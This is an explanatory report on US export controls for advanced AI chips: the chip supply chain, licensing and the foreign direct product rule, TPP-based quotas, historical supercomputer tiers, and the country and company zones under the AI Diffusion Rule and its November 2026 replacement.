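# National quotas and global licensing for advanced AI chips: how they work, how they divide the market, and whether they can be enforced

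## How AI chips are made, sold and brought under export control

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods and know-how may go to which foreign buyers. For decades they mostly covered weapons and whatever might help to make them. In October 2022 the United States began applying them to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), starting with sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for sales of powerful AI chips to any country and capped how much computing power most countries could receive, but BIS never enforced it. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded that rule and replaced it with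 narrower limits on five more countries and on the computing power that companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries rent abroad.

Governments could still return to licensing and rationing chips worldwide. Whether that could work depends a good deal on who makes the chips and where.

### From wafer to data center

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under export control. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first sold for video games and which also suit the huge volume of simple arithmetic in AI. US rules set the threshold mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

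*AI chip components documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, divides an AI chip into a few costly parts. The logic die, cut from a silicon wafer, does the computing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the die and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a single base, usually by a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the logic die stayed at 13–14%.

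A finished chip is of little use alone, so server makers mount several on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and stack the boards in cabinets called racks. One Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). A data center links many racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Chips therefore often cross borders inside complete servers, and the rules have to cover servers as well as loose chips.

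Few companies design the chips. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the computing power from all the major designers to Nvidia, a California company, and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5%. Its figures work out to roughly 22% for Google, 5% each for AMD and Amazon, and 3% for China's Huawei. The count leaves out smaller makers, so the five companies' true shares are probably a little lower.

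None of the four American designers makes its own AI chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that produces chips for other companies, and that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung of South Korea second with 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, third with 5.4%. These are shares of revenue from every sort of chip, including cheap ones for cars and appliances, and they understate TSMC's share of advanced chips. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes TSMC as dominant at 3 nanometers, one of the newest generations of manufacturing,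 and Samsung and Intel as lagging.

TSMC also does most of the packaging, though a shortage has pushed some orders to SPIL in Taiwan and to Amkor and Intel in the United States. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The foundries depend on a few toolmakers: ASML in the Netherlands for lithography machines, and companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States for machines that etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip.

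A regulator counting AI chips would learn far more from packaging plants and memory suppliers than from wafer output. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Phones and laptops use most of the other dies.

The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American companies, though some of their data centers are abroad.

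### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

US chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the act's powers in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The act authorizes the president to control exports, chiefly through the Commerce Department, which keeps a list of controlled items and may require a license to move them.

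"Move" here covers exports out of the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change who has an item or what they use it for within a single foreign country. For a long time it did not cover renting. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the regulations. On that reading, a Chinese company could remotely use chips that nobody could ship to it without a license.

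An export license permits a particular transaction, with a named buyer, quantity and use. Because individual licenses are slow, the regulations also contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without a license if stated conditions are met. For example, under the terms BIS wrote in January 2025, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets a private company receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such items, including by building them into servers. The company's headquarters and ultimate parent must be outside arms-embargoed countries, and its products must go to customers outside those countries. The company may not use the exception to train an AI model.

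BIS officials usually review a license application with a default answer in mind. Under a presumption of approval they grant the license unless something counts against it, and under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review has no default. The AI Diffusion Rule set a presumption of approval for the United States' closest partners and a presumption of denial for Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list includes China, and chip rules usually name Macau alongside it. The rules also apply to companies with a parent company in those places, wherever they operate.

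BIS can change how it reviews license applications without changing the license requirement itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still need a license, but their chances of getting one have changed.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

Most AI chips are fabricated in Taiwan and many never enter the United States, so export controls that stopped at the US border would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists a dozen versions of the rule, including separate ones for Russia, Iran and supercomputers. The version for advanced computing is the one that matters for AI chips.

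A foreign-made chip comes under that version if it meets a test about the product and a test about the destination. There are two ways to meet the product test:

- The chip is the "direct product" of controlled technology or software that is subject to US regulations, meaning that someone used the technology or software directly to produce it.
- The chip comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of US technology, or from a plant with a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

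A company in California might design a chip that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan. A contractor in Mexico then builds the chip into a server, and a cloud company in Brazil buys the server.

Sending a chip's design files from California to Taiwan is an export of technology from US soil, so BIS can regulate it without any special legal doctrine.

TSMC uses the files to make the chip in Taiwan, so the chip itself has never been in the United States. It still meets the product test in two ways, because TSMC worked from controlled American technology and used American machines. The second gives the rule most of its reach, since it would cover even a chip designed in London or Seoul without any American help, as long as one essential machine in the factory derived from US technology.

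The test also depends on the chip's destination. Until January 2025 it covered chips bound for certain listed countries of concern, or for companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A sale from Mexico to an ordinary Brazilian buyer would not have been covered. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS replaced the list of countries with "worldwide", so the chip in the example is now subject to US regulations wherever it goes.

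The shipment from Taiwan to Mexico is a reexport subject to the US regulations. Since November 2026, Mexico has not been among the destinations that require a license, so the contractor can receive the chips without one if it has no prohibited owner, customer or intended use. The chips remain controlled after assembly because the US list also covers computers that contain them.

The sale to Brazil is a second reexport, and this one does need a license, even though nothing has crossed a US border since the design files left California. In November 2026, BIS named Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as posing an unacceptable risk of diversion, the movement of chips to places or users that the rules do not allow. If the buyer were the Brazilian arm of a US company, the seller could ship without a license and report the transaction. If the Brazilian buyer later sells the server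 to another buyer in São Paulo, that sale is an in-country transfer and the license requirement applies again.

In November 2026 BIS removed the quotas and the worldwide license requirement, but the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the agency kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope that the quota rule had given the foreign direct product rule. The firm calls this a major development, which seems right, because US jurisdiction over these chips is still global even though only exports to a short list of countries need a license. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to that list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A government that wanted to restore worldwide licensing would already have half of the legal work done.

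Worldwide licensing is taken seriously mainly because advanced AI chips are made in so few places that BIS can enforce much of the jurisdiction it claims. Four of the five largest designers are American companies that BIS can fine or prosecute at home. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers and cannot run its most advanced lines without American tools, so it stands to lose far more by defying BIS than it could gain from any single sale. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have their own export laws. Enforcement is weakest in China, where SMIC fabricates chips for Huawei. American tools in a Chinese factory may satisfy the product test, but BIS has little means of stopping a sale between two Chinese companies.

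### Bans, licenses and quotas

Bans, license requirements and quotas restrict chip sales in different ways, though news reports often call any of them a chip ban. A ban sets the permitted quantity at zero, so officials don't have to judge individual sales. A license requirement sets no quantity. Officials judge one sale at a time, and the total can grow without limit if they approve every application. A quota fixes the total in advance but may leave open who gets the chips.

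In practice, bans, licenses and quotas overlap. A license requirement with a firm presumption of denial is close to a ban, and a quota far above demand adds only paperwork. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have administered country quotas through licenses, counting approved shipments against each country's ceiling. The government also needs different information for each instrument. To enforce a ban, it has to find out whether any chips arrived. To license well, it has to know who the buyer is and who is behind the buyer. For a quota, it needs all of that and a running total of every seller's shipments.

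### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

BIS issued its first controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on chipmaking equipment appeared on October 25, 2023. Corrections followed on April 4, 2024, in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily gazette. BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers on October 2, 2024, and published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) on December 5. The AI Diffusion Rule came out on January 15, 2025, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed a day later. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published the Affiliates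 Rule on September 30, 2025, then suspended it from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The revised review policy for China and Macau dates from January 15, 2026. The administration withdrew an unpublished draft on worldwide licensing on March 13, 2026. On May 12, 2026, GAO decided that the 2025 non-enforcement announcement was a rule subject to congressional review. The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19. As of December 2026 it is in force, and BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

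## Measuring computing power for a quota

A quota that counted chips would push buyers toward the most powerful ones. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and the GPU in its newer GB300 systems would each count as one chip, though the newer GPU does almost four times as much arithmetic by the official US measure. Designers would also have a reason to combine two chips into one. A chip quota therefore needs to measure computing power, much as fishing quotas usually count tonnes rather than fish.

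A quota needs a unit that can be added up across sellers and chip models, and that an exporter can calculate from a specification sheet before shipping. The unit also has to track whatever the government is trying to limit, which is harder. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which it adopted in 2023 to decide which individual chips need a license. It then reused TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule to add up everything a country had received.

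### Calculating TPP

BIS gives the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter adds up the result for every processing unit on the chip. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations, or "Macs", the chip could theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. Datasheets count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, an exporter can therefore multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them.

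If a chip works at several bit lengths, exporters must use the one that gives the highest TPP. They must also use the chip's speed for "dense" calculations, not the higher speed that manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" ones, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Either way the TPP is about 15,800. A sparse figure would wrongly double it. For the GPU in a GB300 system, Nvidia's rating is about 15,000 trillion dense operations at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000. At 8 bits the same GPU manages about 5,000 trillion, which would give only 40,000, so its official TPP depends on its 4-bit speed. (A GB300 module holds two of these GPUs. The figures here are for one.)

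A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls. A chip reaches that threshold if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

### Why BIS added density and memory bandwidth

In October 2022 the controls applied to a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its chips without reducing their processing power and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged such chips nearly as good for training AI models and dropped the interconnect limit in October 2023, leaving the processing limit to apply on its own. BIS also replaced its first processing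 measure, "bits × TOPS", with total processing performance (TPP), because exporters had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an operation.

Buyers could still buy many weaker chips, each just under 4,800. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600, but a lower threshold alone would have covered discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming chips. So BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. The area includes only dies with modern, non-planar transistors and excludes memory stacks. Newer chips fit more performance into each square millimeter, so density roughly separates them from older ones.

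A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. That is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimeters, almost exactly the size of an H100 die. In effect, BIS took the density of a full-sized chip at the old limit and applied it to smaller chips. Somewhat weaker or less dense chips face lighter controls, and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt from both sets of controls if their TPP is below 4,800. A manufacturer cannot avoid the limits by splitting a processor into several small ones on the same circuit board, because exporters have to calculate TPP and density for the whole board, as CSET explains.

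Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that officials expected the density threshold to capture the A800 and H800. Dropping the interconnect limit would have been enough to capture the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100.

In December 2024 BIS added a limit based on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from and write to its memory. The limit applies to high-bandwidth memory sold separately from processors, and BIS controls any that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area. According to the law firm Cleary, BIS said that all high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded this limit. The control kept Chinese chip designers from buying the memory and attaching it to their own processors.

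Under BIS's January 2026 policy for China and Macau, a finished chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit a product already on sale.

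Density and bandwidth help BIS decide which chips to control and how strictly. Its quotas count only TPP.

### What a ceiling buys

The table converts four ceilings into numbers of chips, using a TPP of 15,800 for the H100 and 60,000 for the GB300-class GPU. The results are rounded.

| Ceiling in TPP | What it limits | H100s | GB300-class GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Rented computing, November 2026 rule | 760 | 200 |
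| 26.9 million | One buyer's small orders in a year, AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | 450 |
| 790 million | One country, 2025–2027, AI Diffusion Rule | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| 5.064 billion | One approved operator in one country, 2027, AI Diffusion Rule | 320,000 | 84,400 |

The three ceilings from January 2025 convert to round numbers of H100s but not of any newer chip, which suggests that officials set them in H100s and then converted the results to TPP.

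A fixed ceiling allows fewer chips with each generation. Buyers lose nothing if each new chip does proportionally more work, but the 4-bit rating overstates the gain for work at higher precision. At 16 bits, 13,200 of the newer GPUs do about a third less arithmetic than 50,000 H100s, although both groups fill the same quota. A buyer that works mainly at 8 or 16 bits would use up quota on 4-bit speed it doesn't need.

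The larger problem is that the computing power needed to train the most advanced models keeps growing. BIS published a schedule for approved operators that rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. It meant these figures to stay about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the clusters needed to train such models. The ordinary country ceiling stayed at 790 million over the same three years. A country's whole quota therefore started about a quarter larger than a single cluster of the scheduled size, but would have been less than a sixth of one by 2027. BIS promised annual reviews for later years but set no figures, so a country planning a data center for 2028 could not have known its limit.

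Thresholds for single chips also become stricter over time unless somebody changes them. BIS kept the 4,800 threshold when it rewrote the rules in 2023 and 2025, and by 2023 that threshold already covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. With either kind of limit, officials may not want the tightening or even notice it.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP is a better measure of a chip's performance in training than in inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Training processes large batches of data at once, so arithmetic is often the bottleneck. During inference, a model generates text one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory for each piece, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed.

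Nvidia's H20, designed for China after the 2023 rules, has a low TPP but high memory bandwidth. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which one of the lighter controls begins. Its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100. Even if a quota in TPP covered the H20, each chip would count as only 15% of an H100, although it can compete with an H100 at writing text. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a license to send China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

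TPP also leaves out networking. Thousands of chips spread over a hundred server rooms can have the same total TPP as one tightly linked cluster, but only the cluster is much use for training a very large model. Better software can also get more out of a country's existing chips without changing their TPP. TPP is a theoretical maximum taken from the manufacturer's claims, so it overstates what a chip delivers when it spends time waiting for data.

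BIS could define a unit that counts more than TPP. Under the January 2026 policy for China, an independent American laboratory must check each shipment's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and on-package memory capacity, usually by testing a sample. But someone would have to decide how much weight to give each measure, the right weights differ between training and inference, and chip designers would work around the new formula as they did with the old ones. TPP is probably good enough for a quota meant to limit the training of large models, but it is a poor basis for limiting how much AI a country can run.

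### The supercomputer tiers of the 1990s

The United States has tried something like this before. During the 1990s it limited exports of "high performance computers" by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the limits back to 1992, when any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a license. The limit rose to 1,500 in 1994, and in January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world into four tiers:

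- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, needed no licenses.
- Tier 2, which included South America, Southeast Asia and South Africa, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing.

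These were limits on single machines. A Tier 3 country could buy as many computers below the line as it liked.

The split between civilian and military buyers was hard to police. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the license rules, and a Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute after a Hong Kong distributor sold it without a license. The administration dropped the split in August 2000. The Tier 3 limit, meanwhile, kept rising:

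| Announced | Tier 3 limit without a license, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 (civilian buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew 27-fold in six years. The January 2001 increase came with the sixth revision since 1993. *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, many office PCs would have needed a license for export to China.

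Officials mostly based each limit on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report justifying the change covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to that speed, and did not assess what any of them would mean for national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis after the limit rose to 190,000, an increase the administration had justified mainly by the availability of such machines. Congress had tried to slow these increases. From 1998 exporters had to give the government advance notice of faster machines bound for Tier 3, and the president could raise the speed that triggered a notice only by justifying the change in writing and waiting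 six months.

GAO's most damaging finding in 2000 was that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit. The components were sold openly, and people in China and India had the skills to build clusters. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO still called the controls ineffective.

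MTOPS was also failing as a measure of single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. TPP has much the same gaps. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen. In January 2001 President Clinton favored ending the computer controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the law required it.

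The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and goods with military uses. In December 2005 the group adopted adjusted peak performance, which is measured in weighted teraflops and counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The United States still used this measure in its export controls on computers in 2023, when one limit was due to rise from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops. Unlike TPP, which rates a single chip, it rates many processors working together. It suits scientific simulations far better than AI, because most AI work uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

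Clustering is less of a threat to a quota than it was to the 1990s limits. A quota adds up the computing power of every controlled chip in a country, so linking chips together does not get around it. But the AI Diffusion Rule's country ceilings did not count chips below the control threshold, so a country could have bought any number of H20s without using up any of its 790 million TPP.

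## Sorting countries and companies into zones

The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped Poland at 790 million TPP but set no ceiling for neighboring Germany, because BIS had put the two countries on different lists. For many buyers, which list a country was on mattered more than the size of any quota.

The rule sorted the world into three groups, which news reports usually called tiers:

- The United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies from these countries could buy as many chips as they liked for use in any of them.
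- Country Group D:5 and Macau. Buyers there faced a presumption of denial.
- Everyone else, roughly 150 countries, with a quota for each.

Even a sale to Germany formally needed authorization, which a license exception supplied. BIS argued that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the buyer is vetted and the country is an ally with strong export controls. It therefore required a license for everyone, then made exceptions.

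Little changed for the embargoed countries, which are those on the D:5 list. The US government keeps that list for arms sales, so it includes Haiti and the Central African Republic as well as China and Russia, and most of its members were never going to buy many AI chips. The quota group was new, and it included close allies.

### Who counted as a partner

BIS gave two criteria for putting a country on the partner list. The country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to offer an environment in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests it shares with the United States.

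Other countries could reasonably claim to meet both. The United States already ranked countries by how far it trusted them with sensitive goods, and the top group, Country Group A:5, had 37 members, including Poland, Switzerland and India. Israel and Singapore were in the next group, A:6, but so was Taiwan, which still became a partner.

Poland is the hardest exclusion to explain. It belongs to NATO and applies the same EU export control law as Germany. New Zealand is not excluded, although its AI industry is also small. Switzerland is excluded even though it takes part in the main international export control groups, hosts one of Google's largest engineering offices outside the United States, and runs a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Swiss neutrality doesn't explain the decision, because Ireland is also neutral and is not excluded.

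BIS had better reason to doubt the other three. Israel has a large chip design industry, but US officials have worried for decades about Israeli technology reaching China, and in 2000 they pressed Israel into canceling the sale of a radar aircraft to Beijing. India trades heavily with Russia, and in October 2024 the United States sanctioned more than a dozen Indian companies over supplies to Russia's military. Singapore has strict export laws, but companies also book sales there for goods that never arrive. Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore in its 2025 fiscal year, while shipments there made up less than 2%.

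The criteria roughly explain three of the five exclusions. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) gives a description of the partner list that fits better: members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, countries with key roles in making AI chips, and close NATO allies. That would account for Taiwan and New Zealand. Keeping the list short was also useful in diplomacy, because it gave countries outside it a reason to negotiate. A quota country could double its ceiling by reaching an agreement with Washington.

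The sorting caused resentment among allies. By the list above, 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the quota group. The Carnegie Endowment warned that rules US officials saw as responsible might look like coercion to other countries.

### A line through the single market

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, ten of the European Union's 27 members were partners. Goods generally move freely between EU members, and most goods with both civilian and military uses need no export license to cross an internal border. But the rule would have required a German distributor selling AI servers to a Polish company to treat the sale as a reexport under US law. Two of the seven sites the EU had chosen in December 2024 for AI supercomputing centers were also in quota countries, Greece and Luxembourg.

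Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, objected on the day the rule came out. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy advanced AI chips without limits.

One defense of treating EU members differently is that they share export control laws but enforce them separately, so Washington had reason to judge each country on its own record. Another is that the limits would rarely have constrained countries in practice. The Carnegie Endowment points out that they mattered mainly to the few countries able to build very large data centers, and that cloud companies based in partner countries could apply for approval to build in most of the others.

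The second defense is fairly good. But the first implies that if enforcement in some EU countries is weak, unlimited sales to Germany are risky too, because AI servers can be moved from Germany to Poland without customs checks. The line would have stopped honest buyers from building large clusters in Poland, but it would have done much less to stop smugglers. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, it complained, among other things, that the rule had demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status.

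### The headquarters test

Sorting by country alone leaves a gap, because a Chinese company can open an office in Malaysia and order chips from there. In 2023 BIS began requiring a license to sell advanced AI chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS justified worldwide licensing in 2025 partly by pointing to press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required.

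With this test, the zones apply to companies as well as territory. Suppose three companies rent neighboring halls in a data center park in Johor, Malaysia, and want the same Nvidia servers. One belongs to an American cloud company, one is Malaysian, and one is a subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. Under the rules in force since November 2026, the American company's supplier can ship the servers and file a report instead of getting a license. The other two companies' suppliers need licenses, and the Chinese subsidiary's supplier would need one even if the hall were in Poland.

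The AI Diffusion Rule used the headquarters test to grant privileges as well as impose restrictions. A company from a partner country could seek a single approval to build data centers across most of the quota countries. A Polish company could not avoid the limits on Poland, a quota country, by building in Germany, a partner country, because the exception for partner countries depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as its location.

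The test is easy to state, but the location of a company's headquarters can be a poor guide to who controls it. A company founded in Singapore with Chinese money and Chinese customers may have no Chinese parent. In its November 2026 rule, BIS tells chip exporters, foundries and data centers to check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau, which takes much more work than looking up an address.

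For about a year, exporters were unsure whether BIS was still enforcing the headquarters test. Rosenbaum and Levitt, of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test, a 2023 requirement, from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the test had lapsed too. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, might have been free to buy the most powerful chips.

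BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied. The requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS's 2025 promise not to enforce that rule had never covered buyers with headquarters or parent companies in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS added that "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator.

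### The 50 percent affiliates rule

A separate rule is based on ownership. The Entity List names foreign companies and people that cannot receive some or all US-controlled goods without a license. A listed company could avoid these restrictions by buying through an unlisted affiliate. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 automatically extends them to any company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The shares add up, so the rule would cover a joint venture in Singapore if one listed company held 30 percent and another held 20 percent. The headquarters test might not cover that venture, since neither listed company is clearly its parent.

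The rule is suspended until January 10, 2027. Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register, it would have returned automatically on November 10, 2026, but BIS extended the suspension just before that date in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) ties the extension to the US-China trade truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), Beijing likewise suspended its controls on 16 U.S. entities for two more months from November 10, to carry out an agreement from the two sides' trade talks. The Affiliates Rule therefore seems to be partly a bargaining tool, and a company planning a joint venture can't tell whether the 50 percent threshold will apply in February.

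### The zones now in force

The November 2026 rule reversed the default in the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a country had a quota unless BIS named it as a partner. Buyers now need no license unless BIS has named the country they are in, provided that they pass the headquarters test and the chips are not meant to be rented out in large amounts to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
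|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No quota | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | Country quota | No license |
| Indian company in India | Country quota | No license |
| Emirati company in the United Arab Emirates | Country quota | License |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Country quota | License |
| US company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Company-wide approval available | No license if the supplier reports the sale |
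| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License, presumption of denial | License |

Most of the named countries are on older lists. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the license requirements that had applied to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the AI Diffusion Rule. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, including several former Soviet republics. D:4 is about missile technology and covers much of the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Israel is also on D:4, but BIS exempted it when it first used the lists for AI chips in 2023.

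BIS added to this group the five countries it had singled out for diversion risk: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of them is under a US arms embargo. Singapore and Malaysia were already at the center of a public case, in which Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was building a large data center in Malaysia, is accused of buying Nvidia chips and rerouting them to China. Both Singapore and the United States are investigating the company. Morrison Foerster also notes that observers expected close questioning from Congress about diversion.

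BIS normally writes export rules itself, but it said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written this one.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list quickly, because US law lets BIS change export controls without first asking for public comment. If a company chose India over Malaysia for a data center to avoid the license requirement, the Secretary could add India to the list before the building was finished.

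The new zones affect chip designers too. Since 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries with a license requirement. A Singapore company designing a chip for a purpose other than AI may now have more trouble getting it made in Taiwan, even if the company never buys an AI chip.

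### Who escapes the five-country rule

A reasonable argument for exempting buyers with an American headquarters or parent is that BIS can investigate and fine an American company far more easily than a Malaysian one. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage unrelated to how careful they are. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier" market, in which local and other non-American operators need licenses but Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not.

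Companies from the former partner countries also lose out. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Japanese or German cloud company could have sought one approval covering Malaysia and Thailand. The new exemption does not cover such companies, although Japan and Germany themselves need no license.

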